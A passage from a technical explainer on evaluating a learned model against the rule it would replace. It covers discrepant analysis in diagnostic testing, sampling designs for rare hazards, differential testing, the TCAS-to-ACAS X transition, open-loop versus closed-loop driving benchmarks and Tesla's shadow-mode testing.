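Small numbers of disagreements need more care. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, has an example in which 36 patients had both CT and MRI scans to look for weak movement of the heart wall. Five patients were positive only on CT and nine only on MRI, giving a statistic of about 1.1. That is no evidence that either scan finds more, but 14 disagreements are also too few to show that the scans are equivalent. With even fewer disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If the candidate alone caught five hazards and the rule alone caught one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22 per cent of the time. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that statisticians often prefer the mid-p version of this calculation, which is slightly less conservative, for small and moderate samples.

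Like the rule of three, the test assumes that cases are independent. It also doesn't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The candidate avoids four missed hazards for every extra false alarm, which most wards would accept, but it would still fail to protect 40 patients whom the current rule protects.

### What happens if agreements count as correct

After reviewing the 400 disagreements, a team will probably want to report what share of hazards the candidate catches. Calculating that share requires the total number of hazards. One shortcut is to treat every agreement as correct, which assumes that all 900 cases where both the rules and the candidate fired were hazards and that all 998,700 cases where neither fired were harmless.

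| Invented example | Agreements assumed correct | True figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1,140 | 1,200 |
| Caught by candidate | 1,100 (96.5%) | 960 (80%) |
| Caught by rule | 940 (82.5%) | 800 (66.7%) |
| Candidate's false alarms | 100 | 240 |
| Rule's false alarms | 60 | 200 |
| Candidate's firings that were right | 91.7% | 80% |
| Rule's firings that were right | 94% | 80% |

The shortcut makes both components look far better than they are, because it counts 140 false alarms that both raised as catches and leaves out 200 hazards that both missed. The candidate appears to miss one hazard in 28 when it actually misses one in five, and a hospital that believed the first figure might cut back on nurses' rounds.

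In this example, the shortcut changes the gap between the two catch rates only slightly, from 13.3 percentage points to 14. It distorts the last two rows more. For both the rule and the candidate, 80 per cent of firings are real, but the shortcut makes the rule's firings look more reliable. This is because the 140 shared false alarms that the shortcut hides are a larger fraction of the rule's 1,000 firings than of the candidate's 1,200.

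### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories used this shortcut for years, calling it *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. When a new test detects infections that the old one misses, a direct comparison counts those detections as the new test's mistakes. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that catches 98 per cent of true cases but appears to catch only 67.1 per cent when compared against a faulty standard. So laboratories ran a third test, the resolver, on the specimens where the first two disagreed, and corrected the results accordingly.

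The dispute over discrepant analysis began with DNA-based tests for chlamydia. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996), a short article in the Lancet, challenged the estimates that researchers had obtained for these tests with the method. Several other critical papers followed. An appendix to the US CDC's *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002) acknowledges that evaluators had used discrepant analysis "universally", repeats the criticism that it probably produces biased estimates, and calls for studies that compare both tests with an independent standard.

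Hawkins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the test manufacturer Becton Dickinson, found no general answer to whether resolving the disagreements is better than the direct comparison, which is also biased, usually in the other direction. Resolving them always raises the estimates above those from the direct comparison, but either set can be closer to the truth. Defenders of the method therefore can't assume that correcting some errors is better than correcting none. In the running example, treating the rule as the truth gives the candidate a catch rate of 90 per cent, and resolving the disagreements raises it to 96.5 per cent, further from the true 80.

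The FDA consulted its expert panels on the question in February 1998, issued a draft in 2003 and published its final guidance in March 2007. The guidance calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". Its example uses the 220 patients from the previous section, on whom the two tests agreed 211 times, or 95.9 per cent. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disagreements. Changing the old test's results to match the resolver raises agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5 per cent. In the revised table, the new test appears to catch 45 of 46 infections, but it actually catches 44 of 51, or 86.3 per cent.

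This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. Even settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would, on average, turn four or five of them into agreements and raise the rate to about 98 per cent.

Resolving the disagreements in a shadow log gives the exact difference in misses, such as the running example's 160 fewer per million decisions, but not the total number of hazards. Those 160 would be a large improvement if there were 1,200 hazards and a small one if there were 20,000. The FDA accepts that a reliable resolver can show which test is right more often, but holds that nobody can then quantify how much more often, which is a little too strict for a shadow log.

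Studies of diagnostic tests still differ in how they use a third test to review disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes retesting 86 conflicting results with a third assay, which matched the new system 55 times and the established one 31 times. The investigators reported this separately and changed none of the original results. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, by contrast, the investigators retested the conflicting specimens for four viruses and judged both assays against the majority result of the three tests. A third result can't change the majority when the first two match, so this method treats every agreement as correct. A team makes the same assumption when it uses a second model to settle disagreements between its rule and its candidate model.

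### Sampling the agreements

The remedy is to review some of the agreements as well. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the statistics for this design, which they credit to a 1998 proposal by Meier. Sort the cases into the four cells, review a random sample from each, and scale up:

hazards in a cell ≈ cases in the cell × (hazards found / cases reviewed)

One invented example has 3,000 specimens and uses the resolver on 200 from each of four cells. The new test's estimated catch rate is 95.6 per cent, give or take 1.4 points. Without sampling by cell, the same precision would have taken about 1,450 resolver tests instead of 800. When cases within a cell have different chances of selection, each reviewed case is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), a statistics tutorial, describes this weighting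 and several alternatives.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, is more cautious. It reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended, and that it is still unclear whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias. This doubt concerns imperfect resolvers, whereas the FDA requires the resolver to be the best available standard. Human reviewers of a shadow log usually fall somewhere between the two.

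The method works easily for the joint firings in the running example. A random quarter of the 900 is 225 cases, of which about 190 will be real hazards, and multiplying by four gives 760. The method works poorly for the decisions where neither component fired, because only 200 of those 998,700 are hazards. A random sample of 10,000 would contain two hazards on average, and about 13 per cent of the time it would contain none. Each one found would count for about 100, so the estimate would jump between zero, 100, 200 and 300. Hawkins and colleagues' savings came from a much more common condition, which affected about two-thirds of their specimens.

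Reviewers' mistakes add to the error in the estimated number of hazards. If they wrongly see a hazard in one harmless case per thousand, a sample of 10,000 yields about ten false hazards alongside the two real ones, and multiplying by 100 to estimate the total turns those ten into 1,000. Every hazard found in this part of the log needs a second, independent review before the count is scaled up.

Sampling therefore has to favour suspicious cases. Suppose the 5,000 silent decisions with the highest candidate scores contain 150 of the 200 missed hazards. Reviewing a random 1,000 of them would find about 30. Each represents five, so the estimate would be 150, give or take roughly 50. This is a far higher yield than 10,000 purely random cases gave. Adding the 150 to the hazards from the other cells makes 1,150, so the candidate's estimated catch rate would be 83 per cent, close to the true 80.

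Rafe and Das did something similar with the reports their keyword rule had passed over. They ran the model on a random 499,306 of them, and it flagged 45. People checked 42 of those and confirmed 14, which scales up to about 148 missed reports across the state and means the rule had caught about 97 per cent. This estimate still relied on the model to find whatever the rule had missed. The cases were too rare for random checks to test this, so the coders concentrated on the reports the model had come closest to flagging. They read 1,446 unflagged reports in all, including every one that scored 0.10 or above, and found no pregnancies and one report they could not settle.

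More elaborate designs spread the effort across the whole range of scores. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides cases into groups and, within each group, favours those more likely to be errors. With 100 labels on a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the estimate's average squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a breast-cancer data set, where the scores were misleading, favouring suspicious cases without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combined method still did better. On another set of digits, grouping made the estimate less accurate. The rarest errors in these experiments affected 0.44 per cent of cases, making them about 20 times as common as the missed hazards in the running example. For problems closer to one in a million, *Needle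 in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) proposes updating the choice of cases as each new label arrives.

Rare errors still take a lot of work to measure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how many violations an automated scanner had missed in records of AI agents at work. The researchers aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's catch rate had wide margins of error.

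The hardest cases to find are those that both components classified confidently. In the running example, 993,700 silent decisions lie outside the suspicious group. A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no hazards, but by the rule of three there could still be nearly 3,000 in the whole group, which would cut the candidate's catch rate to about 23 per cent. Rafe and Das met the same limit when every report below a certain point had the model's lowest possible score, so they could not tell which ones to read. Reviewers then need a way to choose cases that doesn't depend on the candidate. A ward could review patients whose pressure stopped just above 90, or those who went to intensive care within a day, and a bank could start with customers' complaints.

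## Tests on recorded, generated and simulated cases

A shadow log contains only the cases that occurred during the run. Engineers can also test a rule and a candidate on cases they choose, such as stored records, inputs from a generator or scenes in a simulator.

### Differential testing

In *differential testing*, a tester gives two or more implementations the same inputs and examines every difference in their outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use at the computer maker DIGITAL to find bugs in C compilers, the programs that translate C source code into machine instructions. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for every test, which nobody could work out by hand for a million random programs. If several compilers translate the same program and one gives a different result, that program is worth examining.

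McKeeman's generator had to build valid programs because random text rarely got past a compiler's first stage. When compilers produced different results for a program, another tool kept deleting pieces of it as long as the results still differed. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, sometimes after 10,000 compilations. Engineers could do the same with a driving scene, removing parked cars and pedestrians until the rule and the candidate model give the same output. The last object removed probably caused the difference.

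Differential testing has since spread beyond compilers. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) reports that Google adopted it because hand-written test cases could not keep up with a codebase of billions of lines.

When one of the two implementations is a learned model, requiring exactly equal outputs no longer makes sense. McKeeman handled a mild form of this problem by printing only a few digits of each decimal number, so that rounding differences would not count. Choosing a tolerance is harder when the output is an action. Suppose a rule brakes at 4.0 metres per second squared and the candidate at 3.8. Stopping distance is v²/2a, so from 20 metres per second the rule stops the car in 50 metres and the candidate in 52.6. A 5 per cent tolerance on braking would count these as a match even if a pedestrian were 51 metres ahead and only the candidate would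 hit them. Comparing consequences, such as whether the car stops in time, is safer.

A difference may also be an improvement. McKeeman recommended the method for replacing an old compiler whose behaviour customers rely on, and noted that it flags every changed result, "correct or not". The C standard could usually be used to decide which compiler was right, but people have to decide when one side is a learned model. McKeeman's system discarded any test that crashed a comparison compiler, because the aim was not to repair other companies' products. A team replacing a rule should keep the cases where the rule fails, since those failures are the reason for replacing it.

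### Searching for disagreements

Two good systems agree on nearly every ordinary input, so testers have looked for ways to generate inputs on which they disagree. *DeepXplore* (2017) describes a program that does this for neural networks. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so the program can calculate which small change to each pixel of an image would push two networks' answers further apart. It makes such changes repeatedly, within limits that the user sets, such as altering only the lighting or covering part of the picture. It also favours images that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not activate. It exposed thousands of errors in 15 networks, including cases where a self-driving car would have hit a guard rail.

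This calculation does not help with a rule such as "brake below 1.5 seconds". The rule's output is constant on either side of the threshold, so a small change to the input does not show which direction to search. Testers can instead use a search that runs both systems and looks only at the results. For example, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) compares successive versions of an autonomous system on generated inputs to find where an update made its behaviour better or worse. Neither kind of search finds errors that both systems share.

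### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has one of the best-documented cases of replacing hand-written safety rules. Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains the logic of TCAS. The system extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted gap are both below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that provides enough separation, for example 400 feet. Many further rules deal with uncertain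 tracks and with when to strengthen or reverse the advice. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots follow its advice. But as traffic grew, it produced too many unnecessary alerts, and changing any one rule could affect collision risk in ways that were hard to predict.

Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a large table of numbers. The ACAS X tables were optimised, not learned from data. Engineers wrote down a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, set a cost for each undesirable event, and had a computer calculate the best advice for every situation. A situation, or state, consists of the aircraft's relative altitude, their two vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until they are horizontally too close. The calculation, called *dynamic programming*,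 starts at the moment of collision and works backwards:

cost of advice a in state s = immediate cost + Σ (probability of next state s′ × lowest cost available in s′)

Suppose that a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 50 (both figures are invented). If the risk of collision is 2 per cent when the system stays silent, the expected penalty for silence is 200. If telling the pilot to climb reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty for that advice is 10 + 50 = 60, so the system should alert. A few seconds earlier, when the risk with silence is only 0.3 per cent, the expected penalty for silence is 30. This is less than the 50 for an alert, so waiting is better.

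The results can look wrong to someone used to rules. When two aircraft are flying level at almost the same altitude, the best action in the table may be to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. When a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, the best action may be to give no advice. A rule with fixed thresholds might issue an alert in both situations, and a differential test would then list both alerts as missed by the new system.

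#### Comparing the two systems

Engineers compared the systems mostly in simulation. They used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States to build statistical models of how aircraft move near each other, and drew millions of artificial encounters from such models. The main safety measure is the *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these is thought to be an actual collision. Analysts often report a *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

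*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reproduces results from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which also helped design ACAS X. The version tested was still in development.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters, set 1 | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters, set 2 | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
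| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters, set 3 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Alerts when both aircraft are level and 500 feet apart | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
| Advice reversed during the encounter | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS X gave less than half as many alerts as TCAS. Even if all its alerts had coincided with TCAS alerts, its positive agreement with the old rules would have been only 48 per cent. A team that required high agreement would have rejected a system that was safer in simulation and disturbed pilots less.

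As with the updated security-alert models, a better average can hide new failures. At the rates for set 2, the 75 million encounters would include about 32,800 near collisions with TCAS and 27,300 with ACAS X. ACAS X might have prevented 5,500 and caused none, or prevented 10,000 and caused 4,500. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a way to search for near collisions that ACAS X causes. Two copies of a simulator run side by side from the same random seed, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. A search algorithm picks the seeds, which determine how the pilots fly when they have no advice to follow. The algorithm gains points when the ACAS X copy ends in a near collision, loses points when the TCAS copy does, and scores more for likelier sequences of events. This is more efficient than collecting ACAS X's failures and then checking each one on TCAS, because results from both systems guide the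 search from the start.

A simpler version of the search, which tested only ACAS X, found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. In one, a pilot was instructed to climb and took five seconds to respond. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. Apart from this delay, the simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, which real pilots do not always do. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS.

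#### Checking neural networks against the tables

The tables take up a lot of memory on board, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in compressed form. In this case, the goal is for the network to agree with the table. The table has a finite number of entries, so engineers can compare the network with every one. Between entries, ACAS X blends neighbouring values, and testing can only sample the infinitely many possible inputs.

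Researchers therefore turned to *formal verification*, which uses mathematical methods to cover every input in a given range. The compressed tables became one of the field's first test cases. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the intruder is below. Such a proof is much stronger than a million passed tests, but it covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A network could satisfy that property and still differ from the table elsewhere, or reproduce a mistake in the table.

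### Why replay misleads when the output steers

In the aircraft simulations, the system's advice changes the flight path and so changes what the system encounters next. A replay of stored data cannot reproduce this effect. Suppose a driving model steers one degree too far left on a straight road at 10 metres a second. In a replay, each camera image comes from the position of the human driver who recorded it, so the model's error is one degree in every frame and looks harmless. If the model controlled the car, the same error would move the car sideways by 17 centimetres every second. After about six seconds the car would be a metre out of position, and its camera would show a view that the recording may not contain. Replays of chat conversations have a similar weakness, because the user's later messages respond to what the old system wrote.

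Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how misleading tests on recorded drives can be. They trained 45 models to steer, tested each at several points in its training, and compared its steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in a simulator. Among the half with the lowest error, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Such a mistake may last only a second, so it barely affects an average over hours of driving.

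The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test data included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, probably because those views resemble what a car sees after it has drifted. Changing the error measure also raised the correlation, to 0.65 at best. But when *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) retested two of the improved measures on harder driving tasks, it found correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with overall driving quality. The paper's new measure reached 0.69, which would still leave about half of the variation in driving quality unexplained.

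Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative correlation between the open-loop and closed-loop scores of planners, the components that choose a car's path and speed. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. For the closed-loop scores, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road and poor progress. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

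| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | — | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted what the human driver would do drove worst. PDM-Open, which had the highest open-loop score, has no information about other road users and only continues the car's motion along the middle of the lane. IDM, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front, drove better than every learned planner in the study.

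A planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how the car drives. Dauner and colleagues added a learned component to PDM-Closed that changed only the part of each plan beyond the first two seconds. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the simulated car drove exactly as before, because its controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan and the planner makes a new plan before the rest is needed.

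The success of PDM-Closed needs some qualification, because it chooses between 15 possible paths with a scoring formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own, never changes lanes, and receives exact positions for every other vehicle. In the simulator, recorded traffic ignores the simulated car and can drive into it, while reacting traffic is unrealistically passive. The last row of the table suggests another limit of stored data. The recorded human path scores 94 among the vehicles the driver met but only 80 when those vehicles behave differently, presumably because the driver's decisions no longer fit the traffic.

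### Rules and learned planners since 2025

Learned planners have since improved a great deal on nuPlan. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports these closed-loop scores for the same 1,118 scenes.

| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by driving in simulation | — | 93.8 |
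| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rules added | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW, the learned planner that outperforms the rules without using them, was trained without any of the recordings. It learned by trial and error in a simulator full of copies of itself, so its own mistakes affected the situations it encountered during training. FlowDrive learned from recorded human driving, and its score falls by almost six points when traffic reacts. One would expect this from the open-loop studies, but two planners are not enough to establish the cause.

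The rule-based planners' lead also depends on how the traffic is simulated. In nuPlan's reacting mode, the other cars follow the IDM formula, which PDM-Closed extends. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the other cars behave more realistically, rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher. But *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that many learned planners still struggle to match PDM-Closed, and presents a newer rule-based planner that beats both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

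All of these planners do much worse in unusual situations. On interPlan, a set of 80 scenes with roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians, PDM-Closed scores 41, FlowDrive 37 and Mosaic 54. On the ten scenes with crashed cars, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* both score zero, but Mosaic scores 30 by switching between them from moment to moment.

A planner in a real car works from what the cameras and their software detect, not from exact positions. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners under those conditions in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images. Look replaced only the planner in UniAD, a learned driving system, trying sixteen textbook methods in turn and keeping the part that detects other vehicles. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best textbook planner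 raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner, but did no better than UniAD's planner when another car steered directly at it.

This design is useful for anyone replacing one component, because both planners receive the same detections. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the comparison cannot separate bad planning from bad detection. A stronger learned system, WA-JEPA, scores 44.9 on the same scenes, above all sixteen textbook planners.

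Look's results on recorded drives also depend heavily on the measure. In one common collision test, a textbook planner's paths hit something 0.14 per cent of the time and UniAD's 0.53 per cent. In another, cruder test, the figures were 0.75 and 0.28 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Most of the textbook planner's extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the cruder test misplaced its outline.

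### Rare cases and real frequencies

Generated and simulated cases are useful because engineers can produce rare ones on demand and repeat them exactly. *SafePlanner* (2026) ran 20,635 generated scenes through the planner of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour. Manual analysis reduced them to 156 distinct cases with 15 underlying causes. After a repair, engineers can rerun the same scenes to check whether the hazard is gone, which they cannot do with a near miss on a real road.

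The figure of 520 in 20,635, or 2.5 per cent, depends on the generator, which was designed to find dangerous situations. A different generator would have given a different percentage, so the figure can't be read as the rate at which Apollo behaves dangerously in real situations. The aircraft comparison has the same limitation. TCAS had 2.18 near collisions per 10,000 encounters in one set and 411 in another, with the same logic. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the encounters, as reviewers of an unevenly sampled log do, if they know how common each kind is in real traffic. Aviation has radar records for this purpose, but there may be too few for new kinds of aircraft, and the weights then rest on expert judgement.

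A system that passes the hardest generated cases may still fail easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that many test methods assume otherwise. A planner might brake correctly for a car that pulls out 20 metres ahead, but try to overtake one that pulls out 30 metres ahead and hit it.

Simulated inputs also bypass the sensors and data connections that a live system relies on, and stored inputs have usually been cleaned or corrected. The stress tests of ACAS X assumed noise-free sensors. Stored data can still contain errors. Le Large and colleagues found that no planner could have avoided ten of Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions. Five of those ten scenes began in or just before a crash, and the other five contained false or unstable detections that nuPlan treated as real objects.

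The developers of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems and gave them data to correct the simulators. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations across the United States then showed that the traffic-alert logic and the software that tracks nearby aircraft still needed changes. Carmakers can look for similar faults with shadow runs on the road, as Tesla has done.

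## Shadow runs in cars

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every new car would carry the sensors and computer it considered sufficient for full self-driving. At first the software would run without driving, in what Tesla called "shadow mode", and record when it might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been in control. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that chief executive Elon Musk hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of data in the software's favour before letting it take control.

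The plan depended on knowing how a drive would have gone with the candidate software in control. No car can record that, so engineers have to infer it by comparing the candidate's output with something the car does record, such as the output of its existing software, the driver's actions or what happened on the road a few seconds later.

### Choosing a reference

It is easiest to compare the candidate model with the software already in the car, but the candidate can match that software by repeating its mistakes. The driver may notice hazards that both programs miss, so engineers have a reason to review cases where the driver brakes hard and the candidate would have carried on.

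Later events can show whether some predictions were right, without a human reviewer. At its Autonomy Day in April 2019, Tesla gave the example of *cut-ins*, where a vehicle in the next lane moves in front of the car. Tesla's cars saved a clip of about ten seconds whenever this happened. Nobody had to label the clips, because each one ended with the cut-in. A network trained on thousands of them learned the early signs, such as a flashing indicator or a slight drift towards the lane line. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports that the system next learned to identify its own inaccuracies and then ran in shadow mode. Its silent predictions could be checked within seconds, revealing both predicted cut-ins that never happened and cut-ins that the network had missed.

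The network's accuracy could change once it controls the car's speed, because the car will slow down when the network predicts a cut-in, and the larger gap may encourage the other driver to move over.

### The driver as an imperfect reference

Drivers make mistakes, and some make many more than others. *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017) cites British research from 1993 in which young, inexperienced drivers had about six times as many accidents a year as experienced ones. A candidate that disagrees with such a driver about when to brake may well be right.

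Many differences between the driver and the candidate model have nothing to do with safety. A driver may slow down to read a street sign or change lanes to reach an exit, and the candidate, which isn't given the destination, will do neither. A driver who does nothing is also hard to interpret. With cruise control on, doing nothing usually means accepting what the existing software does, so in those cases the driver's behavior is not a reference independent of that software.

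The driver's action can also remove evidence that engineers need. This is the selective labels problem, with the driver as the acting system. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian before the candidate reacts, engineers cannot tell from the log whether the candidate would have braked half a second later or not at all.

The same problem affects road tests in which the software drives and a safety driver takes over when something looks wrong. Engineers usually count takeovers against the software, although some are unnecessary. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines real and simulated traffic and keeps the software running in parallel after a takeover to see whether it could have handled the situation. If the simulated road users are too cooperative, the platform will class necessary takeovers as unnecessary and make the software look safer than it is.

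### Simulating the drive that did not happen

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed a more general solution in 2015 called *virtual assessment of automation in field operation*, or VAAFO. A person or an older automated system drives the real car while its computer runs a simulation in which the candidate drives a virtual car through a copy of the surroundings built from the real sensor data.

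The real and virtual cars start in the same place but separate once they drive differently. If the real car continues at 20 metres a second while the virtual one brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the virtual car is 4 metres behind after two seconds. If the real sensors then detect a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the pedestrian is 24 metres ahead of the virtual car. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, uses this kind of coordinate transformation to keep the virtual car's surroundings valid. The real sensors become less useful as the gap grows, so Wang also gives each virtual car a limited lifetime and starts new ones at set intervals.

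*A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes how VAAFO selects the cases worth keeping. The software first compares the two paths and flags any case in which they differ by more than a set distance. It then tries to establish what was really on the road, because the difference may have come from a sensor error rather than the candidate's driving. Finally, it calculates how dangerous the virtual car's situation was and saves the cases that remain.

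Other road users are the main difficulty. In the example above, suppose another car is following 15 metres behind the real one at the same speed. After four seconds of gentle braking, the virtual car is 16 metres behind the real one, and the software records a rear-end collision. A real driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down. Weber and colleagues describe false alarms of this kind, which someone has to remove by hand.

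To avoid this, they suggest starting from drone recordings of a whole junction. The candidate takes the place of one recorded vehicle, and the others repeat their recorded movements as long as it drives much as the original driver did. If it departs from the original path by more than a set amount, simulated road users that can react replace the recorded ones. The same recordings can also be used to compare several candidates, whereas VAAFO saves only the cases that were difficult for the candidate in the car. The drawback is that the results then depend on how well the simulation represents human behaviour and the car's sensors.

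Testing perception is easier than testing driving decisions. A later study from the same line of work, *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, extends silent testing to lane-marking detection and reports field experiments. The candidate's output doesn't change where the lane markings are, so engineers can check it without working out how the drive would have gone with the candidate in control.

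### How many kilometres are enough

Engineers cannot practically replace simulation before release by letting the candidate drive and counting its crashes, because serious crashes are too rare. *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld, 2015) gives a rate of one fatal accident per 660 million kilometres or so on the German Autobahn in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive three times as far, about 2 billion kilometres, without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

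A good car would probably fail even that test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would complete the distance without a fatal accident only 5 per cent of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to be more than four times as safe. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have a reasonable chance of passing a longer test that allows some accidents, but Winner and colleagues calculate that the distance has to be about ten times the human average between fatal accidents, or 6.6 billion kilometres. Over that distance, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average and the new car would have five. Human drivers would have five or fewer by luck about 7 per cent of the time, so the result would barely count as evidence that the car is safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that testing a fully self-driving system in the United States could take as many as 11 billion miles.

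Some estimates are much lower because they serve a different purpose. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) refers to hundreds of millions of miles, but for covering the range of situations a car may meet, not for measuring how often it kills someone.

A shadow run can easily cover the distance. Winner and colleagues assume that a German driver covers 14,000 kilometres a year. At that rate, 695,000 cars would drive 9.7 billion kilometres in a year and pass 6.6 billion in about eight months. But any crashes on those journeys happen while the driver or the old software is in control. Engineers can examine these crashes to see whether the candidate would have prevented them by braking earlier, which is half of the evidence Musk promised in 2016. The other half concerns crashes that the candidate would have caused. These never appear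 in the crash record, and engineers can estimate them only by simulation.

Wachenfeld concludes that nobody can afford to prove an automated car safe by test driving before mass use. It would be equally hard to prove that a car as unsafe as a novice driver would make the roads more dangerous. Wachenfeld therefore proposes a limited release. Society would decide how many accidents to tolerate, regulators would cap the total distance the new cars may drive, and the cap would rise or fall as evidence accumulated. This resembles a canary release, with the size of each step calculated from the remaining uncertainty. Monitoring would continue even after the cars had proved safer than human drivers, because the proof applies only to past traffic.

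### Tesla removes the radar

In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would stop fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the United States. The earlier system used *sensor fusion*, combining radar measurements with the output of neural networks that processed camera images, so it did not rely on rules alone. The new network had to estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of surrounding objects from eight cameras alone.

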